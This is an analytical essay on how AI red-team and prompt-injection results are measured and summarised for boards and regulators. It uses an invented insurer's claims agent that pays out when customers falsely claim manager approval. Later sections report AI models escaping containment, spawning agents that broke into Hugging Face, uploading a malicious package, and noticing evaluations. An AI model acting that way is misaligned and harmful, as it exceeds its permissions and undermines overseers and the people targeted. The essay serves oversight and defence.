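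Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, so an ordinary fraudster would not necessarily succeed 90 per cent of the time. They also warn against ranking the defences by their results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On one small model, the highest success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. On another it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on every case, so the researchers used 40 cases that they already knew to be vulnerable. No standard multiplier can turn a result from fixed attacks into an estimate for a determined attacker.

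A fixed list can also produce the wrong ranking. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single requests and with longer conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. With single requests, Amazon's Nova Micro failed 64.9 per cent of the time and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 34.1 per cent. Grok did worse in conversations, failing 88.3 per cent of the time against Nova Micro's 30.9. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut that rate to 43.5 per cent, so a buyer also needs to know which mode the testers used.

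Cisco suggests holding back a model for review if its results on the most successful kinds of attack get worse by more than three percentage points. Detecting a change that small requires a larger test than this one, which had 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. A rate near 50 per cent from 97 conversations is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

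### Adding results together

Many of the attacks in a long list of successes may be near-copies of one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes researchers who ran two automated attack tools against a small model, producing 7,132 working attacks with one and 4,282 with the other. They retrained the model on each collection separately and attacked it again. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 cases, and the one trained on the smaller failed in 11. The researchers suspect that both tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked. A difference of eight cases in 40 could be chance, but the larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four set-ups they tried. A report should therefore count distinct techniques as well as successes, as the bank did when it sorted 60 successes into two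 findings.

Totals across different harms are even less informative. Suppose 1 per cent of attempts to read another customer's balance succeed, and 20 per cent of attempts to read the assistant's own written instructions, which is a less serious harm. If testers make 3,000 attempts to read balances and 1,000 to read the instructions, the combined success rate is about 6 per cent. If they swap the numbers, it is about 15 per cent, although the assistant hasn't changed. A bank could improve its combined rate every year by spending more of its testing time on attacks that seldom succeed.

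Even listed separately, the two rates don't show that the assistant protects balances better than it protects instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the requests in one category may be a harder test than those in the other. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of requests come from real use, because the rates then show which harm happens more often.

Managers may also want to combine the results for separate safeguards. The bank's content filter lets through 1.5 per cent of attacks. If a separate test found that fraud monitoring misses 5 per cent, someone could multiply the two rates and report 0.075 per cent, well within the bank's limit. Multiplying is valid only if attacks that get past the filter are no more likely than others to get past the monitoring. If a slow, ordinary-looking series of questions defeats both, the combined rate could be as high as 1.5 per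 cent. The only reliable way to measure it is to attack the system with both safeguards switched on.

### Comparisons within one protocol

But most of these problems shrink when one team tests several systems in the same way, as the AI safety company Gray Swan does for the tracker it publishes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers who hid instructions in the material a model reads compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time, and an open model from Nvidia 94.3 per cent of the time. No ordinary judging error could explain a gap that large, so a company choosing between the two can rely on it.

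It would be rash to read as much into the 0.2-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and the runner-up, or to compare Argon's 2.3 per cent with the 0.2 per cent that Opus 5 scored on a single attempt. Readers also have reason to ask for details of the protocol, because Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, chairs OpenAI's safety committee and the tracker covers OpenAI's models. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its own findings.

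Some evidence suggests that rankings of models can hold even when the models recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. But the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. This was OpenAI's own study of one kind of behaviour, and it didn't involve outside attackers. It suggests that a test can show which model is better even if it predicts poorly how often something will happen.

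A fixed protocol stops working once developers know it. If a test's questions end up in a model's training data, the next version will score better without being any safer. Testers can avoid this by keeping the attacker's resources the same and letting the attacks change. For the bank, that could mean giving testers of similar skill the same tools and number of hours each year. It could also keep a fixed list of attacks to check quickly that old weaknesses have not returned.

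Testers who control the resources used in an attack can also report how much work it took. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested remained vulnerable, so a report that only recorded whether attacks succeeded would not have shown this improvement. However, the time depends on who is carrying out the attack, and a new technique could bring it back down to minutes.

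Besides the minimum entry for each test, different comparisons need different information:

| Comparison | What the report has to state |
|---|---|
| One system before and after a repair | Whether testers could adapt their attacks to the repair; attempts per goal in each round; anything else that changed |
| Two models or products | The settings and safeguards of each; equal goals and effort; the judge's error rates on each; whether either developer could have seen the test |
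| Two attack methods | Tries per goal for each; whether testers tuned either method on the same goals; the result of repeating the plain request |
| Two kinds of harm | Where the requests came from, and why they are equally difficult or typical of real use |
| Results from two teams of testers | Each team's definition of success; which runs it left out; how both judges rate the same sample of replies |
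| A result and a limit | Whether the limit applies to each attempt, each goal or each attacker; the top of the uncertainty range; how many attempts a real attacker could make |
| A total across several tests | Every separate result; how much weight each one has; how many distinct techniques succeeded |

A company can seldom supply these details afterwards unless it recorded each attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because earlier researchers' logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. The bank would therefore need to keep the full record of all 4,000 attempts, including the 3,940 that failed.

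## How much can be left out for a board

The records that make attack results comparable can run to thousands of pages, and directors have little time to read them. In a survey of heads of information security, 95 per cent regularly updated their boards but had only about 30 minutes to do it, according to AlbanyCEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026). The results for one AI system might get five of those minutes.

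A summary can safely leave out a detail if the board would make the same decision whatever that detail was. For example, directors deciding whether to launch a system need to know what a successful attacker gains, but not the name of the attack software. A summary written for one decision may lack something essential to another, so reusing it can be a problem.

### An invented insurer

Consider an insurer whose AI agent handles motor claims. The company and all its figures are invented. The agent reads customers' messages and documents and proposes payments of up to £5,000, and a clerk approves each one. Management wants to drop the clerk's approval. Before the board decides, testers make 1,000 attempts to attack the agent with that approval switched off:

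| Type of attack | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content, such as advice on exaggerating a claim | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Extracting other people's data | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Unauthorised payment | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| All attacks | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Management could summarise these results for the board like this:

> Specialists attacked the claims agent 1,000 times, and it resisted 98 per cent of the attacks. No type of attack succeeded more than six times. Repairs are under way, and a serious loss is unlikely. Management recommends letting the agent make payments without a clerk.

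The first two sentences are accurate but misleading. The 98 per cent figure counts a piece of bad advice the same as a £5,000 payment, and four-fifths of the attempts had nothing to do with payments. The second sentence leaves out the number of attempts, so a director can't tell whether there were six successes in 50 attempts or six in 150, which is a much better result.

Suppose a director believes a false claim has a 2 per cent chance of being paid. If attempts are independent, a fraudster who submits ten false claims at that rate has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one payment. At the measured rate of 12 per cent, the chance is about 72 per cent. Many directors who would accept the lower risk would refuse the higher one.

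### A one-page summary that supports the decision

A better summary labels each result with the number of the finding it is based on. F1 is the payment weakness, F2 the hidden instructions, F3 the data leaks and F4 the forbidden content.

| Part | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | The agent is not ready to pay claims without a clerk's approval. In January 2027, two outside testers posed as customers for five days and attacked release 3.1. They did not test dishonest employees, claims made by telephone, or how soon the fraud team would notice an attack. |
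| Worst material finding | Testers obtained 6 payments in 50 attempts (12 per cent), against the board's limit of 1 per cent. The agent believed customers who wrote that a manager had approved their claim (F1). Separately, 1 of 400 attempts to extract data exposed a claimant's medical report (F3). |
| Change since the last report | After a repair, hidden instructions worked in 6 of 150 attempts, down from 21 of 150 in September (F2). The agent could not propose payments then, so there is no earlier result for F1. |
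| Residual risk and owner | With a clerk approving every payment, the insurer loses money only when the clerk misses a false claim. Nobody has tested how often that happens. Without a clerk, each success could cost up to £5,000 (F1). The head of claims owns this risk. |
| Confidence | High (above 95 per cent) that the true payment rate exceeds the limit. The exact rate is uncertain: the results fit anything from about 5 to 24 per cent (F1). |
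| What would change the conclusion | No successes in 300 varied payment attempts after a repair. A new underlying model or a confirmed false payment would call for another test. |
| Decision requested | Keep the clerk's approval, at about £40,000 a month, until the agent passes a retest in April. |

The page leaves out F4, the forbidden content, because the board would keep the clerk even if F4 had succeeded 14 times instead of 4. But a board deciding whether the agent may advise customers unsupervised would need that result, and could do without much of the material on payments.

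The board's version still mentions the medical report, even though data extraction worked only 1 per cent of the time, because the percentage doesn't show how much harm each success did. Three of the four leaks might have revealed only a policy number, and one serious leak can matter more to an insurer than several trivial ones.

The board needs to know that keeping the clerk costs £40,000 a month. Without that figure, directors would have nothing to weigh against the risk, and keeping the clerk would look like the obvious choice.

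### What the regulator's copy adds

The insurer's supervisor has a different question, which is whether the company tested the agent properly and drew a fair conclusion. Its copy uses the same finding numbers but contains much more:

| Topic | Addition in the regulator's copy |
|---|---|
| Results | All four success rates, their uncertainty, and the number of distinct tricks behind the 20 successes |
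| Attackers | The threat model, the testers' instructions, their tools and their hours |
| Judging | Who decided what counted as a success, how often they were wrong, and the borderline cases |
| System | The model version, the agent's permissions and the safeguards in use |
| Findings | The evidence, severity, cause, repair date and retest for each of F1 to F4 |
| Disagreements | For example, the testers rated F3 as severe and management rated it as moderate, with both sets of reasons |
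| The board's part | The one-page summary, and the decision the board made after reading it |

The last row lets the supervisor check the board summary as well as the agent. If the full results show a 12 per cent payment rate but the summary gave the board only the 98 per cent resistance figure, the supervisor has found a problem with the company's management that more testing of the agent would not reveal.

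### Checking a summary against the full report

Someone who did not write the summary can check it in a few minutes, with the full report open beside it:

- **Every statement traces to a numbered finding or another named record.** "A serious loss is unlikely" fails, because no finding supports it. The £40,000 passes if the finance team has a costing on file.
- **No average hides a severe result.** The checker lists the worst outcome of each type of attack and looks for it in the summary. If it is missing, the author has to explain why it would not affect the decision.
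- **The summary names the untested areas.** The management version named none, so a director could easily assume that the testers had covered everything.

Directors may still misunderstand a page that passes these checks. To test it, the insurer could give the full report to two people with no stake in the launch and the summary to two others, then ask all four what they would decide. If the readers of the summary choose differently, the author has probably cut or blurred something important. Four people are too few for a proper experiment, but enough to catch a bad summary before the meeting.

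### Coloured grids

Many board papers place risks on a grid called a risk matrix, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Green squares mean low risk and red ones mean high risk. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

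*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill and ten pounds is a more serious one. The risk matrix therefore rates the first leak as a medium risk and the second as a high one. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the second.

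Grids do worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, which is normal in security. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, a two-by-two grid splits each scale at 0.5, and risk is frequency multiplied by severity. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both scales, so the grid rates it low. Its risk is 0.14. Another has a frequency of 0.15 and a severity of 0.6, so the grid rates it medium, but its risk is only 0.09. If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do here, every medium-rated hazard is a smaller risk than every low-rated one, so a board deciding which of the two is larger would be right more often if it chose at random.

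Real data are usually less extreme. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) built a grid for 12 infection hazards in Canadian blood transfusions. The more severe infections were generally rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but every hazard with a higher rating was a larger risk. Misrankings appeared only after the researchers added artificial cases that fitted the pattern of the data. However, the grid put hazards that differed a thousandfold in the same green category. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep risk matrices as one source of information but not let them drive decisions.

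Cox's objection also depends on measuring risk as average loss. A board may reasonably worry more about one ruinous payout than about many small ones that add up to the same amount, but multiplying frequency by severity rates the two as equal.

The design of a grid affects how well people read it. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK, using imaginary flood risks. In the first, people who saw a standard grid did no better at comparing risks than people who read a short paragraph. In the second, each step along the grid stood for a fivefold increase. People who saw the steps labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 scored 10.4 out of 18 on average, while those who saw them labelled 1 to 5 scored 7.6.

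Colour can also distort decisions about which repairs to fund. Researchers at Cambridge University's Winton Centre found that people favoured repairs that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. The centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. A manager who knows about this bias could win approval for a cheap repair that only just moves a risk from red to amber, while a more useful repair that leaves a risk in the red zone goes unfunded.

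The insurer has only four findings, so it can list them with their rates and costs and do without a grid.

### Words such as "unlikely"

Management's summary called a serious loss "unlikely", a word people interpret very differently. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways to reduce this confusion. They randomly divided 924 members of the public into four groups and showed them eight statements from US intelligence reports. Each statement contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Readers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writer had in mind, and the researchers compared these ranges with the official definitions.

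| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| The words alone | 32% |
| A link to a table of definitions | 39% |
| A definition that appeared when they pointed at the word | 40% |
| The range in brackets after the word | 66% |

Only about half of the people with a link to the table opened it. A glossary at the back of a board pack would probably be used no more often. Of the four phrases, "unlikely" produced the least agreement with the official meaning.

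Professionals disagree about these words too. Of the 19 avalanche forecasters in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, ten put "likely" at 50 per cent or less, and one thought it meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Official definitions also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 90 per cent at the European Food Safety Authority and 60 to 90 per cent at NATO. The US intelligence definition that Wintle and colleagues used is 55 to 80 per cent. A director who sits on several boards could see the same word used with different meanings.

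Word choice can also push readers towards a decision. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would be effective as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Another group had judged the two phrases to mean the same probability.

Some organisations avoid numbers because they can make a rough judgement look like a measurement. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit resisted numbers for that reason but got used to them over an eight-year trial, and their manager reported that people paid closer attention to the estimates. The insurer can avoid implying too much precision by giving a range and its source. If it has no basis even for a range, it should say so instead of writing "unlikely".

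These experiments tested the public and forecasters, not company directors, who may be more used to reading figures. Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse (2025), in *Where Are We On Cyber?*, found almost no studies of any kind with board members, partly because directors are so hard to recruit. The evidence is still good enough to justify printing numbers in brackets, which has almost no downside.

### How confident the board should be

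Directors also need to know how far to trust the conclusion itself. For safety cases, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing executives a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical level of confidence. Agreement here means that people with different incentives, such as the developer and a regulator, have examined the case and reached the same view.

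Separate ratings help because a single number is hard to produce and easy to misread. Barrett and colleagues found that 95 per cent confidence in a fragment of an argument with only seven parts would require 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, because doubt accumulates as an argument gets longer. Under their method, a more thorough argument can even score lower. They conclude that such numbers are better for comparing versions of an argument than for judging whether an argument is good enough.

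The diagram can be accompanied by a written statement from the person who evaluated the case, so that directors have a named person to question. The evaluator gives a judgement and the reasons for it, says whether the evidence is sufficient, and lists the doubts they explored and the evidence that could prove them wrong.

Some readers may want a "safety case on a page", a compressed version of the argument. Barrett and colleagues warn that it must stay true to the original while emphasising what matters most to the reader. The insurer's version would have three main steps: the agent proposes some false payments, a clerk checks each one, and the clerk catches enough of them. Nobody has tested the last step. If the author cut that step to save space, the argument would look stronger than the original.

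Barrett and colleagues also advise stating the chance that something will go wrong instead of the chance that it won't. In medicine, patients are more willing to take a drug when they hear that 90 per cent of people have no side effects than when they hear that 10 per cent do. By this standard, "resisted 98 per cent" is a poor way to report an attack test. However, reporting only failures could make a board too cautious, so it's fairer to print both the 6 payments in 50 attempts and the 44 refusals.

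They did not test their diagram on executives, but they recommend testing such material in randomised trials or focus groups and keeping its designers out of the feedback sessions. A slide that misleads directors can do as much damage as a fault in the system it describes, yet companies rarely test their board papers this way.

### What directors' institutes and supervisors advise

In the United States, the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) wants board reports to express cyber risk in financial and operational terms. NACD's *Principle Five* (2026) recommends concise dashboards that show the main scenarios, their likely cost, the trend and how the exposure compares with the board's limit. The aim is "not to drown the board in data". In NACD's 2025 surveys, 43 per cent of public company directors and 57 per cent of private company directors considered it very or extremely important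 to improve management's reporting on cyber risk.

*Example Cybersecurity Board Reporting* (Touhill, 2026), a tool that accompanies the association's handbook, provides a format for applying this advice. APRA gives less detail about the format but is firmer about what directors should be able to do.

| Guidance | What the board should receive or be able to do | Length and timing |
|---|---|---|
| NACD | Main scenarios with financial estimates; exposure against the agreed limit; progress on repairs | Concise dashboard, at least quarterly |
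| Touhill | Top five risks on a heat map; measures with targets; incidents; results of audits and penetration tests | Two-page memo and dashboard at every meeting; a 30-minute workshop each quarter; one page within 24 hours of judging an incident material |
| APRA | Understand AI well enough to challenge management; monitor it against the firm's risk limits, with defined triggers for action | No set length |

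The heat map is a kind of risk matrix, so Touhill's format has the weaknesses that Cox describes. The tool reduces them by having companies quantify the effect on the business where they can. Its example measures cover passwords, software updates, suppliers and phishing, but not attacks on a company's own AI, so a firm could meet every target while its claims agent paid 12 per cent of fraudsters.

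Putting a financial figure on an AI weakness is also harder than this advice suggests. The insurer knows that one false payment costs up to £5,000, but it doesn't know how many people will try the trick or how soon someone will share it online, so any estimate of annual loss would depend mostly on guesses about both. The insurer can report the maximum loss per payment and per day with more confidence, and it can lower the daily figure by capping what the agent may pay.

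APRA's triggers are especially useful in a summary because they let a board decide in advance when management must report back. For the insurer, a trigger might be one confirmed false payment or a change of model. But many companies have not set the limits that triggers depend on. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes a small survey of 42 people in which 55 per cent of organisations had not formally defined how much risk they would accept. If their boards are told that a success rate is 12 per cent, they have no agreed way to judge whether that is too high.

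The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) makes a suggestion that would improve most summaries. In a September 2026 review, the FCA observed that firms may need to distinguish between observed risks, evidence about the firm itself and more speculative scenarios, so that they act promptly without overreacting. The review looked at firms' cyber resilience in the face of frontier AI, not at the resilience of their own AI systems, and it set no new rules. The distinction works for AI systems too. The insurer could label its material like this:

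- **Observed risk:** attackers use instructions hidden in documents against AI systems. APRA lists this among the common attack routes it has seen.
- **Firm-specific evidence:** testers obtained 6 payments in 50 attempts on the insurer's own agent.
- **Speculative scenario:** criminals use AI agents to file thousands of false claims overnight.

Without the labels, the third item could easily dominate the discussion because it is the most dramatic. It may still deserve a few minutes, since a daily cap on payments would limit the damage at little cost.

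Firms also told the FCA that advanced models can combine several low-rated flaws into a serious attack, which is a good reason not to cut every minor finding. If a fraudster used F3 to learn a real customer's policy number, a false claim under F1 might look more convincing. The summary's author should therefore ask the testers which findings make others worse, and keep those combinations in the summary.

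### Short papers or full detail

Some directors want short papers because they have little time. One told Opdenbusch and colleagues that a non-executive director may have 16 hours a year to oversee an entire company. Another said they had two minutes for the company's security and wanted a chart showing what had got worse, what it would cost to fix and what the board should approve. Security chiefs find it hard to judge how much detail to include. One said that some directors ask about tiny details, but that at other times the feedback is that the material was too detailed.

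The same 18 interviews, with executives, directors, security chiefs and consultants in the UK, also provide the best argument for giving boards more information. Some directors avoid asking questions because they fear looking ignorant, so they depend on the people who brief them. One non-executive director thought managers could "probably get away with an awful lot". The sample is small and the interviews date from early 2021, but newer technology is unlikely to have made directors more confident.

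Directors can miss serious risks when board papers are too long. In 2026 an Australian federal judge, Justice Lee, ruled on the directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino company with serious money-laundering risks. He criticised "document dumps masquerading as board packs", referring to packs of 300 to 700 pages, according to Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context*. Governance Institute of Australia's *What the Star litigation means for directors* explains that people who write board papers often include everything to protect themselves. Directors then skim and assume that someone will point out anything serious.

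Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* notes that some of the relevant information at Star was buried in appendices, and that the chief executive's reports sometimes understated it. The court held that the non-executive directors could rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to raise serious risks, and found only those two executives in breach of their duties. *ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court later fined them A$700,000 and A$400,000 and banned them from managing companies for six and seven years. The case did not involve an AI system, but it suggests that putting a result in an appendix is not the same as telling the board.

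The law firm Ashurst concludes from the judgment that AI cannot replace directors' genuine engagement with board papers, and that any use of it should be open and follow a formal policy. An AI summary of a long pack can also repeat the original author's emphasis, so it may omit a risk that management played down.

The right amount of detail depends on what the board is deciding. One page is enough for a decision to keep the clerk's approval, because the evidence clearly supports that decision and the board can reverse it in April. If management asked to remove the clerk despite a 12 per cent success rate, directors would need the full findings, since they would be accepting a risk above their limit.

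A summary is least useful when directors doubt the managers who wrote it, because those managers chose what to leave out. Someone independent of management then needs to see the full report. One security chief in the interviews goes through the material in much more depth with the chair of the audit committee before each board meeting. The insurer could have its testers do the same, and let the chair question them for an hour without management in the room.

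## Whether reports change decisions

Companies seldom record what the board would have decided without a resilience report, so it is hard to tell whether the report made a difference. A director can read one carefully and still approve what management had already planned. Most of the evidence consists of events that followed a report, and these may have had other causes.

One experiment with ordinary software avoids this problem. In April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read the memory of many web servers. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the internet for servers that still had the flaw, divided their operators at random into two groups and emailed one group first. Over about eight days, 39.5 per cent of the operators who got the email patched their servers, compared with 26.8 per cent of the others. Because the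 groups were random, the email must have caused most of the difference.

Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks when operators were emailed that their own servers were vulnerable, and the email led some to patch who hadn't acted on general warnings. Most recipients still didn't patch promptly, even though a free fix was available, and many AI weaknesses have no such fix.

### Release decisions

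OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns, and its safety committee has twice asked for a delay. Worrying information can therefore slow a release at a company that collects it, but many companies don't ask for it. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 450 security professionals by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Three-quarters of organisations ranked software from other companies as a top risk, but 86 per cent used suppliers' tools without proof of security testing. Ninety-seven per cent were adding AI features to their own software and services, although 61 per cent of respondents wanted a pause to prepare their defences.

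Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, sees a similar problem among AI developers. She thinks competition is now so fierce that companies may release products they haven't tested enough, according to *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a report by the Polish news outlet TVN24. Her view is consistent with the survey, though it is a regulator's opinion rather than a measurement.

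A report's effect is easiest to see when managers have committed to a plan beforehand. The insurer's managers already wanted to drop the clerk's approval before anyone had tested the claims agent without it. If the board reads that 12 per cent of fraudulent payment attempts succeeded and keeps the clerk, the report very probably changed the decision. If managers propose a launch only after seeing the results, nobody can tell what they would have proposed otherwise.

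### Repairs and retests

Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) shows how often organisations fix the problems that penetration tests find. It uses five years of the company's own tests, which Lagonsin says covered more than 2,700 organisations, and a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners. Testers rated 32 per cent of their findings on AI systems as high risk, compared with 12 per cent for other kinds of system. Organisations had fixed only 38 per cent of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of application.

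These figures need some caution, since Cobalt recommends more of the testing it sells. Its data come from organisations that chose to pay for a test, and those organisations may not be typical. The 32 per cent is a share of findings, so it would rise if testers reported fewer minor flaws in AI systems. AI findings are also probably newer on average than the others, so organisations would have had less time to fix them.

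Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the low repair rate largely to weaknesses in language models, which customers often can't fix themselves. A board that sees only the number of open findings can't tell whether staff neglected them or had no way to fix them.

The survey also found that 57 per cent of executives believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with only 15 per cent of practitioners. This 42-point gap is too large to be chance, since the margin of error would be about 14 points even if only 50 of the respondents were executives. However, the two groups may work for different organisations, and their answers were not checked against repair records. Still, directors have good reason to ask for repair dates and retest results when an executive tells them that repairs are on schedule.

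The fastest organisations fixed half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest group took 249 days. If findings are fixed at a steady rate, about 78 per cent of those in a slow organisation's quarterly board paper will still be open 90 days later, compared with almost none at a fast one. A board can learn more from the age of the oldest serious finding than from a statement that "repairs are under way".

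Cobalt reports that organisations with continuous, structured testing were 4.5 times more likely to fix critical findings within three days than those that tested occasionally or only to satisfy a rule. Frequent testing may speed up repairs, because staff know that the testers will soon be back. But organisations that take security seriously probably test more and repair faster, so the figure can't show that a slow organisation would improve by buying more tests. Finding that out would require assigning the extra tests at random, as the Heartbleed researchers did with their emails.

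Independent figures on AI repairs are scarce. Even the supervised CBEST tests in Britain have produced no published findings about firms' own AI.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause is much stronger evidence of a changed decision than a promise to do better, because OpenAI gave up 11 days of work on its most valuable models during a commercial race. However, the pause was prompted by an incident rather than a test report.

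OpenAI already knew of problems by then. In July, two of its models had generated more than 700 autonomous agents that worked together to break into Hugging Face, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report. By 11 August, the outside researchers testing OpenAI's monitoring system had found several weaknesses. On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Another model got past its containment a month later.

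The earlier information therefore led to action, but not enough to prevent a second failure. The outside researchers had looked for misbehaviour that the monitoring would miss. In September, the monitoring raised the alarm quickly, but stopping the work was slow. OpenAI might have found this weakness earlier with a drill in which staff had to halt a large training run.

The company's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lets readers judge the response by reporting how long each step took and what the company changed afterwards. Advanced training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a research model's output within seconds of an order. The change to the stopping procedure addresses the weakness that the incident exposed, so the incident probably prompted it.

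However, the new stopping time can't be compared with September's delay, which included the time people took to investigate and decide. A drill that starts with the alarm would produce a comparable figure.

OpenAI also published its proposals for safety cases on 28 September, during the pause. It may have been working on them for months, so the timing alone doesn't show that the incident prompted them.

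### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's reports on its own incidents show how a later report can change what readers think went wrong. In July, the company disclosed that its models had "gained unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A reader could reasonably have concluded that someone had set up the tests badly.

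By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents. Its assessment that month, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, looked beyond the configuration mistake to why the models had acted as they did in what their instructions called a simulation. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

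That judgement made a second repair necessary. Engineers can fix a configuration mistake quickly, but a model that disregards evidence of real harm might do so again in a correctly configured system. A board that had read only the July account might have closed the finding once the internet connection had been removed.

It is harder to show what changed inside the company. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2, released in November, escaped far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic may have trained the behaviour out because of the incidents, or the newer model might have behaved better anyway.

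The disclosures had a more visible effect outside Anthropic. At an October meeting with the AI Office's scientific advisers, Virkkunen cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to the Italian news report *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* in Punto Informatico. The other companies may have searched their own records because OpenAI and Anthropic had come forward, though journalists' questions could also have prompted them.

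### The AI Office's first questions

The European Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. A legal summary published by Mondaq gives 29 August, but this must be wrong, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed by 26 August that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The later date was the Saturday of the weekend when Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn.

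The Commission asked about 10 companies with the most advanced models about safety and about 20 others about copyright, by Virkkunen's count. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with her, describes what the Commission wanted to know about safety:

- how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
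- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The third question is unusually useful for a regulator that wants to know whether reports change decisions, because a company has to connect a recommendation to a decision to answer it. Test results alone are not enough. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work, so it may influence the next reports as well as collect information about the last ones.

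The letters, titled "Simple request for information", had legal force. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from model providers, and each request must state its legal basis, purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Mondaq reports that a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for ignoring a request or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If a company doesn't respond, the Commission must send a second request before it can fine them, according to Euractiv.

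After the companies replied, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions on 6 November about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, ECO reports.

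The November questions concerned gaps in the reports the Commission had received, which is fairly good evidence that reports prompt questions. A company that reports incidents one at a time could easily attach a running list with the model, date, country and status of each, so that the regulator doesn't have to compile it. The bank could do the same for its supervisor if customers' details leaked more than once.

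### From questions to orders

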